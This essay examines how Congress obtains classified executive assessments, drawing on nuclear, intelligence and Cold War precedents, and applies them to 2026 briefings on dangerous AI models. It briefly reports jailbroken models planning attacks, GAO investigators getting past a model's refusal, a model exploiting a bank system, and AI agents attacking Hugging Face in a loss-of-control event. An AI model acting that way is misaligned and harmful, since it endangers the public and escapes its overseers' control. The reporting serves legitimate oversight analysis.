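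Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. When the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the overseas weapons were, he sought a place on the joint committee. He got the information after joining in 1971.

The committee insisted on seeing material while a matter was still pending, early enough to affect the decision. From 1951 the commission had to put before the committee, for 30 days, any proposal to share restricted nuclear data with another country. When Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission in the 1950s, withheld information because he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower, Senator Clinton Anderson fought him bitterly. Strauss later declined a second term. The committee's Senate members confirmed his successor only after the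 nominee assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

This closeness caused problems. Craig Hosmer, a representative on the committee, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had over the committee that was supposed to oversee such programmes. Most members wanted to expand nuclear power, and so did the commission, which was also responsible for its safety. By 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee the following year.

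The arrangement also left most members of Congress knowing little about nuclear policy, because the committee guarded its secrets from other committees. They voted as it recommended, and it settled many important questions in private with the executive. An AI committee on the same model might have prevented officials from hiding a bad test result, but if its members were enthusiasts for American AI, the public might still not have learned of the result.

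The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence. The Senate left this idea out of its 2004 reforms. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the intelligence committees already had the same legal right to be informed. The joint committee had obtained more information under that right, partly because it controlled all nuclear legislation and partly because presidents seldom resisted. It could also block some executive decisions directly, a power that the Supreme Court ended in 1983.

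### Wiretaps and interrogation

After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court warrant. The White House told a small group of congressional leaders and forbade them to discuss it with others. One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. After a briefing on 17 July 2003, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he couldn't ask an aide to type the letter. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices and released the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had exposed the programme.

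Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that senators have many tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. Rockefeller could have objected more forcefully or tried to cut off the money. But he would have had to persuade colleagues without telling them what he objected to, and he wasn't sure his own objections were right. A ranking member who had an hour with the Model X assessment and suspected that 40 practice networks were too few would be in the same position.

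The briefings may also have broken the law. In January 2006 Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service concluded that, if the NSA's programme was not a covert action, telling only the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the duty to inform the full committees. This is the closest precedent for a restricted AI briefing, since the programme was also secret and important without obviously being a covert action. By January 2010 the directors of National Intelligence and of the CIA had criticised limiting notice of such matters to the Gang of Eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010).

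The other dispute was about what officials had told members of Congress. In September 2002 the CIA briefed Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Porter Goss, its Republican chair, on the interrogation of terrorism suspects. The agency had waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, the month before. In May 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker, accused the CIA of misleading her. She recalled officials telling her that government lawyers considered waterboarding legal but that interrogators were not using it. Goss wrote that the members who attended such briefings had understood what the CIA was doing. The CIA released a list of its briefings, which described this one as covering the techniques interrogators had used.

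The list did not settle the matter. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, defended his officers but told Congress it would have to judge the list's accuracy for itself. Senator Bob Graham, who kept detailed notebooks, found that three of the four briefings the CIA had listed for him had never happened, and he said the agency had accepted the correction. The record required by the 2010 law would help with such an error because it must show who received a notice and when, but it does not have to show what officials said aloud. If an agency described an AI model's hacking ability in an unrecorded briefing, members could again dispute what they had been told years later, after an attack.

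### Leaks, and the case for narrow briefings

Officials justify small briefings by citing the risk of leaks. A leak about an operation in progress can get people killed. In a 1991 report, members of both chambers agreed that notice should be restricted to the eight members only for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own staff just as strictly.

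Legislators and their staff have leaked or been careless in a number of cases:

- In 1974 Representative Michael Harrington revealed secret testimony about CIA operations in Chile.
- In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy admitted that he had shown a reporter a confidential but unclassified draft report of the Senate intelligence committee. He had already left the committee.
- In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli disclosed that a Guatemalan officer on the CIA's payroll had links to two killings.
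- In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's former security director, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

Torricelli believed he was exposing a crime, and Leahy's leak did not involve a classified document. The largest known leaks, such as those by Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, came from people who had access through the executive branch. That doesn't prove that legislators are more careful, because far more people in the executive branch have access and members of Congress are harder to prosecute. A count of leaks from each branch would be hard to trust, because investigators often fail to identify the leaker and officials sometimes leak on their superiors' behalf.

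An administration may also restrict Congress's access to intelligence before it knows who leaked. In June 2025 reporters obtained a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months. President Trump had said that the strikes obliterated its main sites. Within days, news reports said that the White House planned to put less classified material on the network it uses to share documents with Congress. Officials pointed out that the assessment had appeared there shortly before the leak, but offered no public proof that a legislator or aide was responsible. Democrats suspected that the White House objected mainly to the assessment contradicting the president. An AI assessment that embarrassed the White House could lead to the same dispute.

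That October the administration reportedly briefed about a dozen Republican senators, and no Democrats, on its military strikes against boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the exclusion indefensible. Officials briefed leaders of both parties about a week later. Fear of leaks can't easily explain the exclusion, unless the administration thought that only Democrats would leak. The Gang of Eight rule guarantees places for both parties, but it would not apply to a briefing on an AI model.

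Supporters of narrow briefings argue that members who attend can still take their concerns to the president and use the budget to stop a programme. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service reply that members can't conduct real oversight if they can't take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to colleagues, and that presidents have overused the procedure. Both arguments are about covert action. The case for secrecy is weaker for most AI assessments, because a leaked test score wouldn't expose an agent in the field. An agency could still brief fewer members on any intercepted messages in an assessment.

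### What a member may reveal

The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution gives unusual protection to a legislator who reveals something alarming from a secret assessment in Congress. Nobody may question members "in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The courts extend this to committee work and other legislative acts, so prosecutors cannot charge a senator for reading a classified document aloud in a hearing.

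Senator Mike Gravel relied on the clause in June 1971. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government was suing to stop newspapers from printing them. Gravel called a night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read from the papers for hours and placed them in the public record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to release them as a book.

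When a grand jury tried to question one of Gravel's aides, the case went to the Supreme Court. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the court held, by five votes to four, that the clause protected Gravel's conduct at the hearing and equally protected an aide who helped him with legislative work. The clause did not protect his arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not part of the Senate's business. By the same reasoning, a senator could read the Model X finding into the record without fear of prosecution, but she would risk prosecution by giving it to a newspaper or posting it online.

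Congress can still punish its own members under the clause. Every representative must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow, and the House ethics committee can investigate a breach. Senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service, but their ethics committee can investigate leaks from the intelligence committee. Either chamber can expel a member by a two-thirds vote.

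Congress also has an authorised way to publish classified information. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to release information it holds, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar rule. Republicans on its intelligence committee used it in February 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, after President Trump had approved the release. A minority that wanted to publish an AI assessment would have to win over some of the majority, and if the full chamber voted, most members might never have read the assessment.

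## Congress's attempts in 2026 to learn what the government knows about AI models

In 2026 members of Congress learned about dangerous AI models mainly from the companies that built them and outside experts. They also asked the executive branch several times for its own account. As of early December, no public report showed that officials had given a committee a capability assessment from the classified process. The intelligence committees may have received one, because they rarely announce what they hear in closed session. Senator Warner's claim in June about Mythos and the classified systems suggests he, at least, had heard something from the NSA.

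| Session in 2026 | Who briefed | Audience | Classified? | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April briefings | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos demonstration, reported in June | Anthropic | Committee chair Andrew Garbarino and others | Behind closed doors, classification unclear | Yes |
| Briefing arranged by Senator Sanders, September | Three outside experts | Senators of both parties | Private, apparently unclassified | Yes |
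| Briefing demanded by Senator Schumer, September | Administration officials | All senators | Yes | No sign of it by 4 December |
| Briefing scheduled by Senator Cruz, November | Administration officials | Senate Commerce Committee | Yes | Postponed, and no sign of it by 4 December |

Government officials were supposed to brief only at the last two.

### What the companies showed the House

In April Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the same day, according to Anews, a Turkish news site relaying a report by Axios. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it feared the damage the model could do by exploiting security flaws, while OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers. A committee aide said the sessions covered recent models and their effect on the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched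 on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" copying of American models.

It is a little odd for a company to give a classified briefing about its own product, since the government normally can't classify what a developer produces by itself. Perhaps the companies discussed weaknesses in government systems, or the committee wanted its staff to be free to bring up secret material. Whatever the reason, an aide who attended could not repeat the classified parts to a colleague who lacked a clearance, even if the company would have been willing to tell that colleague the same thing.

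Committee members attended a separate briefing that week on jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. The demonstrations showed how such models could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. On leaving, Representative August Pfluger said that what he had seen after "just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary.

Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, also used the word "scary" after Anthropic privately demonstrated Mythos. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), which relays his interview with Punchbowl News, Mythos followed Anthropic's instructions to find a weakness in a banking system and use it to take money out of accounts. It then found the same flaw again and repaired it.

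Garbarino learned from this that the model could do real damage, but he apparently still didn't know what Congress should do about it. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said. He also estimated that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI. That was an informal estimate, but he had spent months holding private roundtables with AI executives and chairing hearings on AI, so he was in a better position than most to judge. He praised the president's June order and backed a proposal for federal AI rules from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

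### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something at least once, but the company chooses the task and can rehearse it. To judge the danger, members who watched Mythos empty bank accounts would have needed to know whether the banking system was a copy of a real one, with its usual defences, and how many times Anthropic had tried this before it worked. They would also have needed to know whether a criminal could have got the public version of the model to do it, or whether Anthropic had switched off the safeguards.

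If the developer of the hypothetical Model X gave a demonstration, it would probably show the model breaking into one of the 31 practice networks where it succeeded, and not mention the nine where it failed. The government's assessment would contain all 40 results. Officials could also run the same tests on a competitor's model. A company usually lacks the access to do this and has little reason to do it fairly in front of Congress.

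Anthropic's interests here are unclear. A frightening demonstration supports its decision to restrict Mythos, but it is also good advertising for a product that can find and repair flaws in a bank's software. Another company might prefer to show Congress a model refusing a dangerous request. Either demonstration could be honest and still give members the wrong impression.

A government assessment isn't neutral either. The White House wants America to lead in AI and might prefer not to hear that a popular model is dangerous, while an agency that wants a bigger budget might stress the danger. Because the company and the agency have different reasons to slant their accounts, a legislator who had both could compare them, but in 2026 most members of Congress had at best the company's account.

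Some congressional leaders seemed content with this. When Congress returned from its summer recess in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson proposed that it meet with top AI executives, an idea he said he had raised with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He opposed emergency legislation, which he thought would make America lose the race with China. A meeting would have given members more of the kind of information they already had, although executives do know more about their own models than anyone else.

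### The Senate asks for the rules

On 3 August the Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior administration officials about the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, their first question was about the public process and standards for deciding that a model is risky enough to restrict.

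The senators' main argument was that customers may switch to Chinese models if American ones can disappear overnight without explanation. MeriTalk reported that they thought a good process would ultimately need a statute.

The senators' request was modest and did not include the test results of any particular model. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, and Gillibrand is also a member, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. That committee has a stronger legal claim to secret information than any other in the Senate. Either it had not received the standards, or the senators knew something about them and wanted a version they could discuss in public.

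The format they proposed would have served both purposes. Officials could have put anything about foreign adversaries or test tasks in the annex, so those subjects would not have been a reason to withhold the rest. But the 30 days ended in early September, and on 10 September CBS News reported that the framework for testing models was still unpublished.

On 24 September, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, was pressing the White House and had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids. On 6 October, two Democratic senators demanded answers about the industry's influence on the unreleased framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Their question was reasonable because several large AI companies had read a draft that Congress apparently had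 not. A week later, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* still listed who had access to the framework among the things outsiders didn't know.

The same autumn, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of the new Super Intelligence Force, and to the president's science adviser. The letter called for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Concern about the administration's approach therefore came from both parties, though Democrats pushed harder on secrecy.

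### Outside experts and the demand for officials

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, turned to outside researchers instead. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported on 9 September that he would hold a bipartisan briefing the following week on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, senators would hear for an hour on 16 September from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become one of the technology's best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. No AI company had a speaker on the list. Three days after the planned date, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT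 professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, treated the briefing as having taken place.

Experts like these can give senators a view that no company has edited. Cotra could describe what the agents had done because she had examined evidence of it herself. However, Sanders chose all three speakers for a briefing on the dangers of AI, so senators were unlikely to hear the case for worrying less. The speakers also could not tell senators what the NSA had found. Even if officials had given them access, they would not have been free to discuss it in an unclassified session.

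On 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded that officials give all senators a classified briefing, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) by the local news site FingerLakes1. He wanted to know how the administration tests advanced models before deployment and assesses severe risks, how it was keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how it would defend hospitals, water systems, election systems and other services from AI-enabled attacks. He did not propose a date or name the officials who should give the briefing.

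Schumer had arranged a briefing like this before. In July 2023 about 70 senators attended a classified session on AI, which he called a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The briefers included the deputy defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the president's science adviser. Schumer then led the majority under a Democratic president. In September 2026 he led the minority, and Trump wrote on the day of the demand that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

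By 4 December there was no public sign that Schumer's briefing had happened. Secrecy is unlikely to explain this, because a briefing for 100 senators is hard to hide, and in 2023 reporters knew the speakers' names within a day.

### The postponed Commerce Committee briefing

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, came closer to getting officials to brief members. In November he scheduled a classified briefing for the committee, then postponed it a few days beforehand. The public knows about it from an email by his staff, which Brugger reported in *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*.

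The planned topics included Mythos before, during and after an unspecified event (perhaps its release or the June restriction), and what the government knew about "non-public loss-of-control events", with the Hugging Face attack as the example. A loss-of-control event is one in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer meant to impose. The phrase "non-public" is ambiguous here. Senators may have wanted to know how early officials heard about the Hugging Face attack, or whether there had been other, undisclosed incidents. The committee would also have discussed what new powers Congress might give the government.

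Three of the officials due to speak had been closely involved. Jeffrey Kessler was the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, which the department had used against Anthropic in June. Sean Cairncross was the National Cyber Director, whose office had refused two weeks earlier to release the testing framework. Ethan Klein worked for the president's science adviser. No one from the NSA was among the reported names, so senators might have learned more about the government's decisions than about its test results.

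Cruz's office did not explain the delay. The *New York Times* had just reported that Kessler had intervened in his department's investigation of a company suspected of supplying Nvidia's advanced chips to China. That report may be why Cruz postponed, but nobody has confirmed it. By 4 December there was no public report that the briefing had been rescheduled or held.

Cruz postponed this briefing, but the executive can also delay one by not sending its officials. In June 2025, days after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the Trump administration put off classified briefings for both chambers on the day they were due. AP's *Trump administration postpones classified briefings for lawmakers on Iran* (2025) reports that the Senate session moved by two days so that the secretaries of defence and state could attend. Schumer called the delay "outrageous", while a Republican leader said that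 the situation was still developing. The delay was short, and arguably gave senators better speakers. A delay of several weeks to a briefing on an AI model would matter more, because the company might release the model in the meantime.

### A test that Congress commissioned itself

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditing agency that works for Congress, gives legislators a source of evidence that belongs to neither the companies nor the president. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming Democratic chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse AI products already on sale.

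CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Two of the four produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. One refused at first to explain how to build a device, but the investigators got around the refusal. They then consulted experts and visited sites to check whether the plans were accurate.

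The GAO found that the details were not novel and that many were available on the internet. It identified speed as the danger, since work that could have taken a person weeks or months took hours. The companies largely replied that they were continuing to improve their safeguards.

The GAO's tests were a real check on what companies tell Congress, and any member or voter can read its 61-page report. But the GAO tested models that were already on sale, with their safeguards on, while the government can test a model before release and with its safeguards reduced. The GAO also reported its results months after the tests, when several of the companies had already released stronger models. Its tests covered attack planning, so they do not show whether the NSA is right about which models can break into networks. Congress would need the NSA's results or its own laboratory to check that.

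### What the November elections change

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will take the committee chairs, which will let them set agendas and issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas his colleagues will issue.

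The change matters because a minority party depends heavily on the chair. In late November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained that its Republican chair had left the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about export controls. Himes could only issue a statement and promise to pursue it the following year. From January a Democratic chair will decide whom to interview and can request a clearance for an AI expert on the committee's staff.

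Hassan has promised to hold one of her first hearings on the risks of AI. Schumer, whose party re-elected him as leader on 1 December, can schedule his own Senate briefing, but he will still need officials to attend and provide information.

It is less clear which committee would receive an assessment. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who ran against Schumer for the leadership, had backed a joint House-Senate committee, which would resemble the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, at least in form. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its contacts in companies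 and intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong after an incident. A caucus is a voluntary group without subpoena power, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to share.

The executive will still decide which outsiders may read an assessment, because the elections do not change who controls classification. A committee can subpoena a document, but the executive can refuse by claiming executive privilege, and the court fight can outlast a two-year Congress. A new law could require disclosure, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on advanced AI by early December. The Democrats have neither the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate nor the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto by Trump.

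Subpoenas may work better against companies. A developer's own test results are normally not classified, so a committee could demand all of them, including the failures a demonstration would leave out. The developer would have few grounds for refusing, although it could ask the committee to keep its commercial secrets confidential. The developer could not, however, hand over a classified government result that officials had shared with it. The new majority on the Senate intelligence committee can also start the process for publishing secrets against the president's wishes, but only secrets the committee already holds.

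### Open hearings or closed sessions

The new majority will also have to decide how much of this to do in public. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, want a series of public hearings early in the new Congress. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, published on 30 November 2026, they blame Schumer for doing much of the Senate's earlier work on AI in private.

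In 2023 Schumer organised nine private meetings for senators (some accounts count eight), called the AI Insight Forums. The guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2024). Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone there whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that they all raised their hands. Because the meeting was private, no transcript shows what kind of role each of them had in mind, and nobody could hold them to their answers later.

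Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not assess the executives' claims. The forums led to a report that emphasised funding and had little on safeguards, and bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data all stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy contributed to the bills' failure because, without public hearings, few people understood the proposals or why they were needed.

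The first criticism is persuasive, and it applies equally to Garbarino's roundtables and the Mythos demonstration. An independent computer scientist in the audience might have asked how many attempts the bank test took. The second is harder to accept. Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one in March at which Hickok testified, and they did not produce a law either. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and a disagreement between the parties could have stopped the bills even if the meetings had been public.

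Schumer's defence in 2023 was mostly about education. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings* said the briefings, which preceded the forums, would help senators gain experience with a technology new to most of them. The Senate AI Working Group, which he ran with three colleagues from both parties, added that AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. If Garbarino is roughly right about his colleagues, many members need to ask very basic questions, and they may be more willing to ask them without cameras. Companies may also be franker in private about an unreleased product. But Congress can still hold a public hearing after a private briefing, and neither of these reasons explains why the Senate kept no full public record of the forums.

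Classified sessions have a stronger justification, because officials can't lawfully discuss intercepted messages or secret test tasks in public. Hickok and Rotenberg reply that even the commission on the September 11 attacks valued public hearings, but the commission also reviewed a lot of secret material in private.

Voters can't tell whether a classified briefing was any good. In September 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a legally required classified briefing on defence strategy. In Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", and Mark Kelly said he left with more questions than he had brought. Jim Banks, another Republican, said Colby had answered everything he asked. When reporters asked Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, he said he would not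 discuss a classified session.

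## Three secret assessments that became political: Soviet missiles, Iraqi weapons and TikTok

Outsiders can sometimes judge a secret briefing years later, once the government has released the documents behind it. They can now judge the estimates of Soviet missiles that John F. Kennedy heard about as a candidate in 1960 and the estimate of Iraqi weapons that Congress received before it voted for war in 2002. The briefings on TikTok that members of Congress attended in 2024 are still mostly secret.

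### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Over the next three years many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building ICBMs much faster than the United States was. They called this supposed shortfall the missile gap.

The secret evidence on Soviet missiles was thin. For most of the 1950s the CIA had no spies with access to the missile programme, and the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country. The CIA, the State Department, the armed services and others still had to write joint judgments, called National Intelligence Estimates. In February 1960 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, in an estimate the Office of the Historian reproduces as *Soviet Capabilities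 for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

According to a declassified Defense Department history, a small group of analysts concluded in April 1960 that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, and the group's chairman told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that the agencies admitted in August that they could not positively identify any operational launch site except the test range. They based three possible building programmes on what Soviet planners would probably want and how Soviet factories usually worked. The Army and Navy thought the smallest was the most likely, the Air Force chose the largest, and Dulles chose the one in between. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a memo from May 1961, records how many missiles each of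 them had expected the Soviets to have by mid-1961.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | Army and Navy 200, CIA 400, Air Force 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |

The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, the journalist Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Even the Army and Navy estimates had been more than ten times too high. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, point out that the Air Force exaggerated the most and also had the most to gain. It wanted money for its own missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them.

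Some of this disagreement had already reached the opposition party through a company. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the manufacturer of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington took him to argue the point with Dulles. Lanphier had a commercial reason to alarm Symington, because his employer was more likely to win a large contract if the Soviet programme looked bigger.

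### What Dulles told Kennedy

Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, shortly after the Democrats nominated him, and covered Soviet missiles among many other subjects. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day quotes Dulles's letter to President Eisenhower about the session. When Kennedy asked how the United States itself stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department.

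The reply left Kennedy with half of the comparison. *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history in the National Security Archive, reports that his staff asked for a briefing from Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, and that the White House refused until late August. The White House worried that Kennedy would hear different accounts, since Gates was playing down the danger while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, an Air Force general, was playing it up. This was a real problem, but a single account would have hidden the experts' uncertainty from Kennedy. Dulles briefed him once more before the election, for about half an hour on 19 September. Dulles's notes list eight topics, which do not include Soviet missile numbers.

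Day argues that Kennedy knew roughly what the agencies believed, and rejects the common story that he talked about a missile gap because nobody had shown him the intelligence. The agencies were wrong, and their error helped him. Dulles kept close to the official estimates, and the agencies did not approve the August one until nine days after the July session, so Kennedy probably heard the February figures of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles. In late 1957 the United States had planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961, so anyone who compared the two would have seen a gap.

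In the October debates Kennedy predicted that the Soviets would outnumber America in missiles by 1961, 1962 or 1963. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* criticises him for relying on the Air Force's numbers over the administration's. That is fair, although he also said that he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that in an age of uncertainty he would rather err on the side of security. The administration had also made its own numbers harder to believe. In January 1960 Gates had told a House committee that officials used to report what the Soviets could theoretically build and would now report what they probably would build. The new method was better, but it made the threat look smaller at the start of an election year.

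Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who often went with Dulles to his congressional briefings, remembered that people who wanted a new administration "were finding support in our Estimates". Dulles had his staff prepare a chart to prove that they had not doctored the figures. Soviet leaders may have known more about the estimates than American voters did. John Prados, a historian on the JFK Library's panel, said that Moscow had recruited an American colonel who could read them, so Nikita Khrushchev could find out whether his boasts were working.

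Kennedy won narrowly. Within a few weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters informally that there was no missile gap. Time's *Defense* treated the slip as the new administration's first embarrassment. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in an interview kept by WGBH that they had found the idea of a gap "a hundred and 80 degrees off", because America was ahead. Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles that spring.

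Photographs from the new Corona satellites settled the question. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of 21 September reproduced by the Office of the Historian, lowered the agencies' estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done a lot to spread the idea of a missile gap, published the gist of the new estimate in the *Washington Post*. Kennedy later joked, in an Oval Office recording, that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

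Officials who assess an AI model have an advantage over the analysts of 1960, because they can test the model itself. But if they tried to forecast what a Chinese laboratory will be able to build in two years, they would be inferring it from intentions and production capacity, as those analysts did. Showing such a forecast to an opposition candidate would not make it correct, and might give her a frightening number to use in a debate.

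### Briefings for candidates and former presidents

Dulles was following a custom that President Truman began in 1952, when he let the CIA brief both nominees, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Helgerson writes in *Getting to Know the President* that the briefings are meant to prepare the winner for office and to help the CIA build a relationship with him. No law entitles a nominee to a briefing. The sitting president offers it as a courtesy and can decide what it covers, which matters when the president or vice president is the other candidate.

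In August 1960 Kennedy's opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, asked Dulles whether Kennedy was hearing about secret operations, particularly those against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. When Dulles indicated that he had told Kennedy a little, Nixon replied, "Don't tell him anything. That could be dangerous." In October Kennedy's campaign publicly called for help to Cuban exiles who wanted to overthrow Castro. Nixon assumed that Kennedy knew the CIA was already training such exiles. He felt that he had to protect the operation by attacking the idea, so in a televised debate he called the proposal irresponsible, even though his own administration was secretly preparing a similar policy.

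It is still unclear what Kennedy knew. Nixon accused him in 1962 of having known about plans to invade Cuba, and Dulles attributed the accusation to a misunderstanding. Two of Kennedy's speechwriters contradicted each other, though neither had attended the briefings. The CIA's historian searched its records and found only that Dulles had listed Cuba as one trouble spot among many. Nobody had written down exactly what Dulles said, and the same was true of the CIA's briefing of Nancy Pelosi in 2002.

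In later campaigns, the CIA generally kept covert operations and sensitive collection methods out of candidates' briefings until after the election. According to the agency's own history, an uninformed candidate may say something that embarrasses her or complicates policy later. Under this practice, a nominee in 2028 might hear in general terms about foreign states' use of AI but would be less likely to hear about the classified benchmark. If the president left AI out of the briefings altogether, she could not appeal to anyone.

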